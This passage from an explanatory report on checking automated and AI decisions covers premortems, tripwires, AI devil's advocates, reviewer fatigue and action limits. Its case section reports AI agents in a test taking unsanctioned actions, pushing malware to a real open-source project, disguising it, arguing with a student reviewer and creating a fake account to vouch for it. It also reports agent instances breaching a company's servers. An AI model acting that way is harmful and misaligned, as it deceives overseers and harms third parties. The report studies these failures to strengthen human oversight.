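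Later trials are more encouraging. Collins describes a 2016 trial by Gallop and Bischoff in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges found that teams using a premortem identified significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams using ordinary brainstorming. The premortem teams were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. In an earlier trial, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks did, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident to begin with.

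EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, also judged premortems favourably after reviewing 39 of them at the Savannah River nuclear site. This experience from real projects is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a trial because the reviewers were assessing a method their own industry had adopted.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) presents the main evidence against premortems, from four studies with 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident, but also more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Premortems did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results. Participants worked alone on personal goals, so a team with a manager responsible for changing the plan may do better.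 There is better evidence that premortems help people find problems than there is for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but little evidence that premortems lead to better outcomes.

### Independent red teams

A red team is a group from outside the project that attacks the plan, often by acting as an enemy or a criminal. The work usually takes three to ten people several weeks. The organisation gives the team a question and access to the plan, the team looks for ways to make the plan fail, and the plan's owner has to answer the team's findings in writing. The team should report to somebody other than the owner, who could otherwise easily suppress unfavourable findings.

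In 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the opposing force, or red team, in a large US military exercise called Millennium Challenge. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, then used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do, and he stepped down. They had a reasonable motive, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise the rest of the plan. But an organisation that cancels a red team's victory also has to study that victory separately, or it wastes the warning.

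Nearly all the evidence for red teams consists of stories like this one. They show that a red team can find a serious weakness, but not how often it does so or whether the same people would have found more using another method.

### Why none of these methods fits inside a fast cycle

The table summarises what each method takes and how well trials support it. The times are rough.

| Method | People | Time | Support from trials |
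|---|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | 4 to 8 | 1 to 2 hours | Very little |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | 1 or a small group | Hours to days | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Devil's advocate | 1, plus the group | Part of a meeting | Weaker than sincere dissent |
| Premortem | 4 to 6 | About 45 minutes | Finds more risks, with unclear effects on results |
| Red team | 3 to 10 | Weeks | Very little |

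None of these methods could help a crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile. They are nearly as impractical when there are too many decisions for people to check. A 45-minute premortem with five people takes 3.75 person-hours, so holding one for each of 1,000 actions a day would take about 470 people working eight-hour shifts. Researchers have tried to adapt premortems to tighter schedules. In *Improving Planning*, for example, teams drawn from 52 Army cadets used them during field exercises with limited planning time. But even a short premortem requires a team to stop and talk before it acts.

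### Challenging the rule before anyone uses it

Organisations can instead challenge a whole class of decisions before they let a machine make them. A bank that installs a rule for blocking payments has made one decision, which then takes effect thousands of times. If the rule blocks 1,000 payments a day for a year, a premortem takes 3.75 person-hours, or about 0.04 seconds per payment, so the bank could justify the time for a red team as well.

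People also have time at this stage to ask questions that would be useless in an emergency. The Patriot's designers could have spent weeks working out what else flies like an anti-radiation missile. Before the war with Iran, a red team could have asked how many buildings on the target list had changed use since anyone last looked at them, and checked a sample against recent satellite images.

The group needs to define the class narrowly enough for one set of assumptions to cover it. "Targets on the list" is a poor class if some records are a week old and others are ten years old, because one assumption about age can't be right for both. Somebody also has to repeat the challenge when the software, users or surroundings change. The group considers typical and extreme cases without seeing the ones that will come up, so it can approve a sensible rule that turns out badly for a particular person.

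### Tripwires for a payment rule

Challenging assumptions before deployment establishes only that they seemed reasonable at the time. To find out when an assumption stops being true, an organisation can set a tripwire, a measurable condition that shows the assumption has failed and triggers a stop or a review. To set one, the organisation writes the assumption as a statement that could be false, chooses a measurement that would change if it were, and decides in advance on a threshold and what happens when the measurement crosses it.

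Suppose a bank's software scores every payment for fraud risk and blocks those above a certain score. It blocks 1,000 payments a day, and in testing 60% of the blocked payments were fraudulent. All the numbers here are invented.

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers behave as they did during testing | Blocks this hour, compared with the same hour in the past four weeks | Twice the average | Hold suspicious payments instead of refusing them, and call the analyst on duty |
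| Most blocked payments are fraudulent | Staff contact 50 randomly chosen blocked customers a day | 20 or fewer frauds | Raise the score needed for a block, and review the rule that day |
| Staff can reverse a wrong block within an hour | Age of the oldest unanswered complaint | 45 minutes | Stop blocking payments under £100 until the queue clears |
| The software receives complete data | Share of payments with no location data | 2% over five minutes | Switch to an older rule that doesn't use location |
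| Criminals haven't worked out the rule | Confirmed fraud among payments that score just below the limit | 50% above last quarter's average | The fraud team redesigns the rule within a week |

A sudden doubling in blocked payments could mean that customers have changed their habits, perhaps because of a holiday, or that criminals are attacking the bank. The increase alone doesn't show which, so the response has to be acceptable in both cases. For example, the bank could hold a payment for a short check, which would stop a thief and only mildly inconvenience a customer on holiday.

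The complaint threshold is 45 minutes rather than an hour so that the bank can act before the assumption fails. The bank can let software carry out this response and the switch to the older rule without waiting for anyone, because both reduce what the machine may do on its own. The tripwire for detecting that criminals have learned the rule is unavoidably slow, because customers may take weeks to notice missing money.

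Setting a threshold means choosing between false alarms and missed failures. If the true share of fraud stays at 60%, a daily sample of 50 will contain 20 or fewer frauds about once a year by chance. If the share falls to 40%, the tripwire has a 56% chance of going off on the first day and more than a 90% chance within three days. But if it falls only to 50%, the chance is about 10% a day, so the bank could easily go a week without noticing. Raising the threshold to 25 frauds would give a 56% chance of catching this smaller fall on the first day, but would also cause about three false alarms a month. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a wrong block does compared with an unnecessary review.

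Writing good tripwires is harder than it looks. It is much like the last step of ACH, in which analysts list future events that would support or undermine their conclusion. Dhami and colleagues examined 68 events listed by the trained analysts in their study and found that only 19 would clearly have counted against the analysts' conclusions. Another 22 would have supported them, and 27 could have done either, depending on the circumstances. If a measurement would probably be the same even if the assumption were false, the bank needs a different measurement.

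### Failures that nobody imagined

Tripwires catch only the failures that somebody thought to measure. Suppose the rule starts blocking 20 legitimate payments a day from members of a small immigrant community who send money to relatives abroad. Total blocks rise by 2%, and the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent falls from 60% to about 59%, so no tripwire goes off. If these customers also don't complain, perhaps because the bank's complaint form is only in English, the bank may not find out for months.

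Measuring results instead of causes helps with part of this problem. If an earthquake led thousands of customers to send small donations to an unfamiliar foreign account, the number of blocked payments would jump, even though nobody had planned for earthquakes. Small groups are harder to protect. The bank could calculate separate figures for different kinds of customer, but only for the kinds it thinks of. It should also have someone read a few complaints and blocked payments each week without looking for anything in particular.

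People can also ignore a tripwire. If CNN's account of Minab is right, commanders bypassed warnings that the target records were out of date. The bank should therefore decide in advance who may override each response, and require that person to give a reason.

### When challenge becomes a ritual

An organisation can hold every premortem on schedule without ever changing a plan. Klein himself later co-wrote an unpublished paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used the method in American national security planning, warn that officials can use it to weaken a strategy or to delay it in a hopeless attempt to remove every risk. News of the exercise can also leak and damage support for the plan. Miller and Rosenblum therefore ran their premortems quietly, with a trusted group and no written record.

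Secrecy may make people more candid, but it conflicts with the use of tripwires, because an assumption has to be written down before others can reliably monitor it. Without a written record, the people running the system a year later may also never learn that anyone had doubts. A reasonable compromise is to record the assumptions, measurements and thresholds, but not who raised them.

The easiest way to tell whether challenging plans has become a ritual is to count how many plans changed as a result. If a company has held 50 premortems and changed nothing, it is much more likely that nobody was listening than that every plan was excellent. The count is imperfect, because teams can inflate it with trivial changes.

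### An AI that argues against the proposal

An AI challenger could avoid some weaknesses of human devil's advocates. It has no job to lose by arguing against a manager, and it can prepare an objection in seconds. That is far too slow for a price swing lasting 25 milliseconds, but it could help with large numbers of decisions that can each wait a little. However, people would need time to read the objections, and at two minutes each, 1,000 a day would take about 33 person-hours.

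The most relevant experiment is in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). In it, 120 groups, mostly of three people, predicted whether criminal defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI model. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences out of its training data. On the cases the groups saw, the model predicted correctly for 37.5% of the defendants in that category and 62.5% of the rest. Some groups also had a chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, as a devil's advocate. It argued against either the group's majority or the AI's prediction, either once at the start or throughout the discussion.

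Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the AI's prediction throughout made groups significantly more accurate. The improvement was small and barely passed the usual statistical test. Even if none of the versions had any effect, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one result like this. More importantly, none of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, and the improvement came mainly from cases involving the kinds of defendant the AI had been trained on. People in the most accurate groups also thought they had done worst and gave their teammates low ratings.

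Later experiments used better models, but mixed dissent with other kinds of help. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 1,475 people in 281 groups who had to choose a city for a sporting event. Members of each group had different information and had to share it to find the best choice. An AI facilitator based on GPT-4o got people to share more, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the decisions.

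Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with a similar task. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates, which they could do only by combining what each member knew. GPT-5, which wasn't given the right answer, monitored the chat and could summarise it, encourage a quiet member to speak or argue for an alternative if the group agreed too quickly. With GPT-5, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without AI.

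That is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it came from the dissent, because the AI provided all three kinds of help. Groups with the AI also sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement, so it may have helped mainly by organising the discussion. The participants were strangers choosing between candidates with clear ratings, which is very different from officers choosing a target. The experiment supports using AI to help groups share what they know, but only weakly supports using it to argue against them.

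An AI can also make it easier for junior people to disagree, although this doesn't always work as designers expect. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI regularly offered its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could privately send the AI an objection, which it reworded and presented as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study didn't measure whether the decisions were better. In the related *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior felt less alone because of the AI's dissent, while another thought it wasn't worth the effort if the outcome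 would be the same.

### Blind spots in the challenger

If an AI objects to every proposal, the fact that it objects doesn't help people tell good proposals from bad ones. Only the content of its argument can help, and that depends on what it knows. Chiang and colleagues gave their chatbot another AI's prediction but did not tell it that a category of defendants was missing from that AI's training data. They suggest that this information might have helped groups recognise when to distrust the prediction. Today's models argue much better than the study's GPT-3.5 chatbot, but without that information they would still have had to guess that the data was incomplete.

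The same problem would have arisen at Minab. An AI that challenged the target using only the military's database would have read that the building was part of a naval base. It might have questioned the choice of weapon or the time of day, and the officers could have been reassured that it raised no more serious objection. A challenger is more useful if it has separate information, such as public maps, and a description of how the system was built and where nobody has tested it. Using a model from a different developer may also help, although models trained on similar text can share mistakes.

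Before relying on an AI challenger, an organisation can test it on old proposals, some with known flaws. With 20 flawed proposals and 20 sound ones, for example, testers can count how many flaws the challenger finds and how many sound proposals people reject because of its objections. The test should include flaws that the original system missed, because the challenger is meant to find those.

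## Approving or refusing a decision

After people have checked the information, their interpretation of it and their assumptions, somebody still has to approve or refuse the decision. This is the check most people mean by "a human in the loop". It is hard to assess from outside, because someone who clicks "approve" without looking leaves the same record as someone who thought about it for an hour.

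### What an approval step consists of

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's files and asks the user for permission to run a command that deletes a folder called "old backups". The user sees the command and the folder's name, but not what is in the folder. They can take as long as they like, but they want the job finished and have already answered 40 prompts today. They could open the folder, which would give them evidence that the agent didn't select, but nothing on the screen suggests doing so. They can refuse, but then the job will take longer, and they will probably never find out whether refusing prevented anything.

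Changing any of these details can make the same button offer much more protection or none. An officer who has to justify refusals to a commander, but not approvals, will soon learn to approve. A reviewer whose "no" only adds a comment to the file can't stop the decision, so their approval isn't needed either.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) ask who the human in the loop is, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human to make a system sound safe. They cite a review of over a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions rather than creative work, and where the AI alone was better than the person alone.

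Those are averages, so a reviewer could still prevent a rare disaster while getting more ordinary cases wrong. But an organisation that adds a reviewer to prevent rare disasters should have some evidence that this works.

### Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

Automation bias can be very strong, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

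| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how often radiologists make mistakes at work.

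Anchoring is a related tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel influenced people who had no reason to trust it, so telling reviewers to distrust an AI may not be enough to stop its answer from influencing them.

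Approval fatigue builds up over a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

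Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic replacement for the prompts, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had little to lose. People who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain some of the decline. About five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had much chance to get tired, which is arguably more worrying than the decline.

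Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. If the same rates applied to 1,000 automated actions, cutting the errors from 100 to 10 would still reduce the number the reviewer misses from 16 to 3. The better machine would be safer overall, but the reviewer would catch 7 errors instead of 84.

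### Measuring a reviewer

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates are weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

To measure a reviewer, an organisation needs two figures, the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejects and the share of right ones that the reviewer accepts. Suppose three people each review 1,000 suggestions, of which 30 are wrong:

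| Reviewer | Overall rejection rate | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3% | 27 of 30 (90%) | 967 of 970 (99.7%) |
| Random | 3% | 1 of 30 (3%) | 941 of 970 (97%) |
| Anxious | 50% | 27 of 30 (90%) | 497 of 970 (51%) |

The careful reviewer is excellent but has the same overall rejection rate as the random reviewer, who is useless. The anxious reviewer catches as many errors as the careful one but also blocks half the good suggestions. Subtracting the share of right suggestions rejected from the share of wrong ones rejected gives a useful summary of each reviewer's performance. The difference is about 90 percentage points for the careful reviewer, 41 for the anxious one and roughly zero for the random one.

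People can easily overlook the error of refusing a correct suggestion, because refusing feels safe. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans with and without an AI. Half the scans showed a severely narrowed valve, and the AI correctly flagged all of those. The cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate for severe disease was 20.6% without the AI and only slightly lower with it. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which the pressure across the valve is deceptively low, and they kept making these errors even when the AI flagged the disease correctly.

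To calculate either figure, an organisation must know which suggestions were wrong. It can plant errors, or have someone thoroughly recheck a random sample of both approved and refused suggestions. Judging one person takes many cases. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so small tests are better for comparing whole teams or ways of working.

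### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a trusted AI getting worse. Their randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in November. The 48 participants, described as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that they were told had been 96% accurate in validation.

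The researchers had edited the AI's suggestions so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten. For the last ten recordings, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the suggestion before answering, while the other half had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

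Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. At the start, they were less accurate than the AI alone. Later they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than unaided people, measured by the first answers of those who judged before seeing the AI's suggestion.

The last ten suggestions were all wrong. Participants rejected 58% of them, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

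Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last ten recordings, people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, and the researchers had predicted the opposite. It is safer to conclude that judging first didn't protect people than that it harmed them.

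The participants' confidence offers a possible explanation. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers during the experiment, although those answers remained about as accurate. This confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard about the 96% accuracy doubted themselves instead of the machine. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

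This was a laboratory task with no patient to examine and no medical history, and the AI failed completely within 40 recordings. In practice, a fault might be subtler and doctors would be busier. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also watch for faults across many patients, for example by checking whether the share of people the AI classifies as abnormal has shifted. No individual doctor sees enough cases to do that well.

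### When judging first does help

Earlier studies were more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to change ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. They tested three designs, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs, as a group, than when simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

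In Fogliato and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

Time pressure may also matter. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When people saw the automated advice before inspecting the image, the shorter time lowered their performance, just as it did for people with no aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter time did not measurably lower it. But people using the aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

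These studies suggest that judging first is worth trying when reviewers are at least as good at the task as the machine and have time to do it properly. It may also help them keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues point out. But it does not reliably protect against a machine that has started to fail, particularly if reviewers believe the machine is more accurate than they are.

### Twenty seconds per target

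Approval can become a formality even when somebody's life depends on it. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for the article said that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

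According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were right, and then let officers rely on the list. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly checking that the target was a man. One said they had "zero added value as a human".

That check would catch a woman the software had wrongly marked, but not a civilian man who had the same name as a militant or was using a militant's old phone. If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake.

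The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did. Both could be partly true about the review, because an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who finish it in 20 seconds. Records of how long officers spent on each target, what they looked at and how many targets they refused would help settle the question, but the military hasn't published any.

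### Microsoft's digital escorts

A reviewer can also have enough time but not enough knowledge. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. These engineers weren't allowed direct access to sensitive data, so Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the commands for them.

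An engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would copy the engineer's commands into the government system. Some escorts were former soldiers who had little programming experience and were paid little more than the minimum wage. One escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

Microsoft said the arrangement followed government requirements, escorts received training and it had other safeguards. Within days of ProPublica's report, the company announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's systems. The report discussed the risk and didn't identify an actual attack.

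The escort case involved no AI, but someone who approves an agent's commands without being able to read them is in the same position as an escort. More time wouldn't help either of them much. They need training, a more skilled reviewer, or a way to test what a command does before it reaches the real system.

### The student who stopped an AI's malware

Human review worked much better in July 2026, during an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute had given AI agents a hacking exercise on a practice network, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

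In the most serious case, an agent submitted a code change containing malware to a public software project called myNetwork, wrongly thinking this would get it into the practice network. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, drawing on Reuters reporting, describes how the attack failed. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with Demir. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes one of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair". A second account, also created by the agent, then claimed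 to have reviewed the change independently.

Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI and started to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

Demir had the means and time to run the code and see what it did, so he didn't have to rely on the agent's description. Refusing the change did very little harm, since the project could manage without it. The doctors in the heart-sound study also had independent evidence, but a faint murmur is more open to interpretation than a program installing malware.

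AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, while SC Media suggests that the maintainer had help from a volunteer who happened to look. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have caught it alone. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. One success is also weak evidence of how often such reviews succeed, because malicious changes that reviewers miss go unreported until someone finds them.

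### Improving an approval step

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous, and a reviewer who sees them all catches about seven of the dangerous ones (13.6%, the same rate as Anthropic's testers). If a filter sends the reviewer only the 1,000 riskiest requests, including 45 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer has to catch just over 15% of those 45 to do equally well. That seems achievable, since dangerous requests are now nine times as common and the reviewer has ten times as long for each request. But nobody reviews the five dangerous requests that the filter missed.

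If designers don't limit approval requests, users often will. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections were probably about what the user wanted, not about safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few meaningful decisions than with a long series of small ones.

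Giving reviewers independent evidence is probably the most valuable change, if they can understand it. For the "old backups" folder, the prompt could list the largest files and when anyone last opened them, using information collected by software other than the agent. Mitchell and colleagues write that the human must be able to "independently see into the loop".

Planted errors can also keep reviewers in practice. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets later. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will only get better at spotting the planted ones.

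The case for rotating reviewers is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to protect attention, but they didn't test it. If fatigue caused the entire decline among Anthropic's testers, and a fresh reviewer started again at the early rate, rotation would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from about 5% to 17%. That would help, but most dangerous commands would still get through.

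A second approver helps only if the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. But in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs in a simulated flying task were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had failed to report, and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems.

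In its study, Anthropic also ran an automatic check on the dangerous commands its testers had reviewed, and the check missed 116 of them. The testers had refused six of those 116, or about 5%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but each checker seems more likely to miss a command that the other missed. It makes sense to keep the second approver from seeing the first one's decision, and to give the two different evidence where possible.

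### When approval is worth the delay

The average value of asking for approval is roughly:

p × r × H − (1 − p) × f × C − T

Here p is the share of requests that are wrong, r is the share of wrong requests that the reviewer rejects, and H is the harm one wrong request would do; f is the share of right requests that the reviewer rejects, C is the loss from each of those rejections, and T is the loss from the reviewer's time and the delay.

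Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, and each prompt takes the reviewer ten seconds, which costs about 17 pence at £60 an hour. Ignoring the cost of refusing good requests, the prompts save money if a dangerous action would do more than about £1,200 of damage. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 5%, that threshold rises to about £3,300.

Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when mistakes would be serious. But the organisation still has to assume that most of the dangerous requests will get through, and has to keep its other protections in place. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its study found that typical users review badly. The recommendation is consistent with that finding if the reviewers are skilled, have time and see only a few requests.

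If reviewers refuse bad requests no more often than good ones (r is no higher than f), they do no better than a machine that refuses at random, and the approval step adds only delay and perhaps a false sense of safety. This happens when reviewers can't understand the request, see only the information the machine selects, or don't have enough time to check it. It also happens when a refusal doesn't stop the action, however good the reviewer is.

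The formula treats each request separately, but prompts affect one another. If approval fatigue is real, every unnecessary prompt makes reviewers a little less likely to catch a dangerous one later. A prompt that the formula barely justifies is therefore probably harmful, and the company with the "old backups" folder should start by removing prompts about files it can easily restore.

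## Limiting, stopping and undoing automated actions

Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command when they saw one, and a system that acts in milliseconds leaves no time to ask anyone. People can instead decide in advance by approving an action envelope, which is the set of actions a machine may take without further approval, within limits that an accountable person sets. Any action outside the envelope either waits for a person's approval or is unavailable.

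### What an action envelope contains

Suppose a company has software that isolates a computer, meaning that it cuts the computer off from the network, when it appears to be infected. The software has to act within seconds because malware spreads quickly. But it sometimes isolates a healthy computer, whose user then can't work until someone reconnects it. The company might set these limits:

| Part of the envelope | Example |
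|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Isolate a computer, but never wipe it |
| Targets | Office laptops and desktops, but no servers |
| Rate | 5 computers a minute |
| Total | 50 computers isolated at once |
| Duration | Each isolation ends after four hours unless an analyst extends it |
| Reversibility | An analyst can reconnect any computer with one command |
| Expiry | The permission ends after 90 days unless the owner renews it |
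| Owner | The head of network security, by name |

Each isolation lasts up to four hours, while the software's permission to isolate anything expires after 90 days. Someone then has to review the limits of that permission again, because the network or the software may have changed.

The software must wait for an analyst before isolating a server, because doing so could stop everyone's email. It should have no password or permission that would let it wipe a disk. An instruction not to wipe disks is a much weaker safeguard, since the software could malfunction and wipe one anyway.

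*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much a system may do by itself: the consequences of the action, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily they can verify it, and how exposed it is to attackers. The first three favor letting a system isolate a laptop from the network automatically. Wiping a disk is hard to reverse, and it is rarely urgent once the computer is off the network.

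### Deriving a limit

The harm that a faulty system can do before people stop it is roughly:

rate of action × harm per action × time to notice, decide and stop

Suppose the company can tolerate 50 computers wrongly isolated, and its staff need 10 minutes to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the software. The limit is then 50 / 10 = 5 computers a minute. This assumes that every isolation is wrong, which is too pessimistic for a normal day but about right when the software is badly malfunctioning.

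The response time is the hardest number to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Time to notice, decide and stop | Computers isolated at 5 a minute | Fastest rate that keeps the harm to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 | 5 a minute |
| 30 minutes | 150 | 1 every 36 seconds |
| 8 hours | 2,400 | 1 every 10 minutes |
| 3 days | 21,600 | 1 every 86 minutes |

*When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach ran for three days before OpenAI's security team realised that the company's own agents were responsible.

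A company should plan for how long its staff take to respond on a bad night, not on average. It also needs to limit the total number of automated actions. If the software must stop after isolating 50 computers, an error can isolate no more than 50, even if nobody notices until Monday.

Tight limits can also prevent the software from containing an attack. If malware infects 20 computers a minute, software that can isolate only 5 a minute will fall further behind. An attacker who knows the limit could also trigger false alarms until the software has used up its 50 isolations, and then attack for real. The software should therefore alert a person as soon as it reaches a limit. The company could also allow a faster rate when two independent detectors both detect an attack.

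### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already down on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greek debt, when they fell another 5–6% in a few minutes. They recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

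At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used traders as well as programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

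High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, passing the same ones back and forth, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program sold faster as trading volume rose.

The program's rate limit was a percentage of a number that other machines could raise. A fixed maximum number of contracts per minute would have prevented this feedback, as would an instruction to stop selling if the price fell too far.

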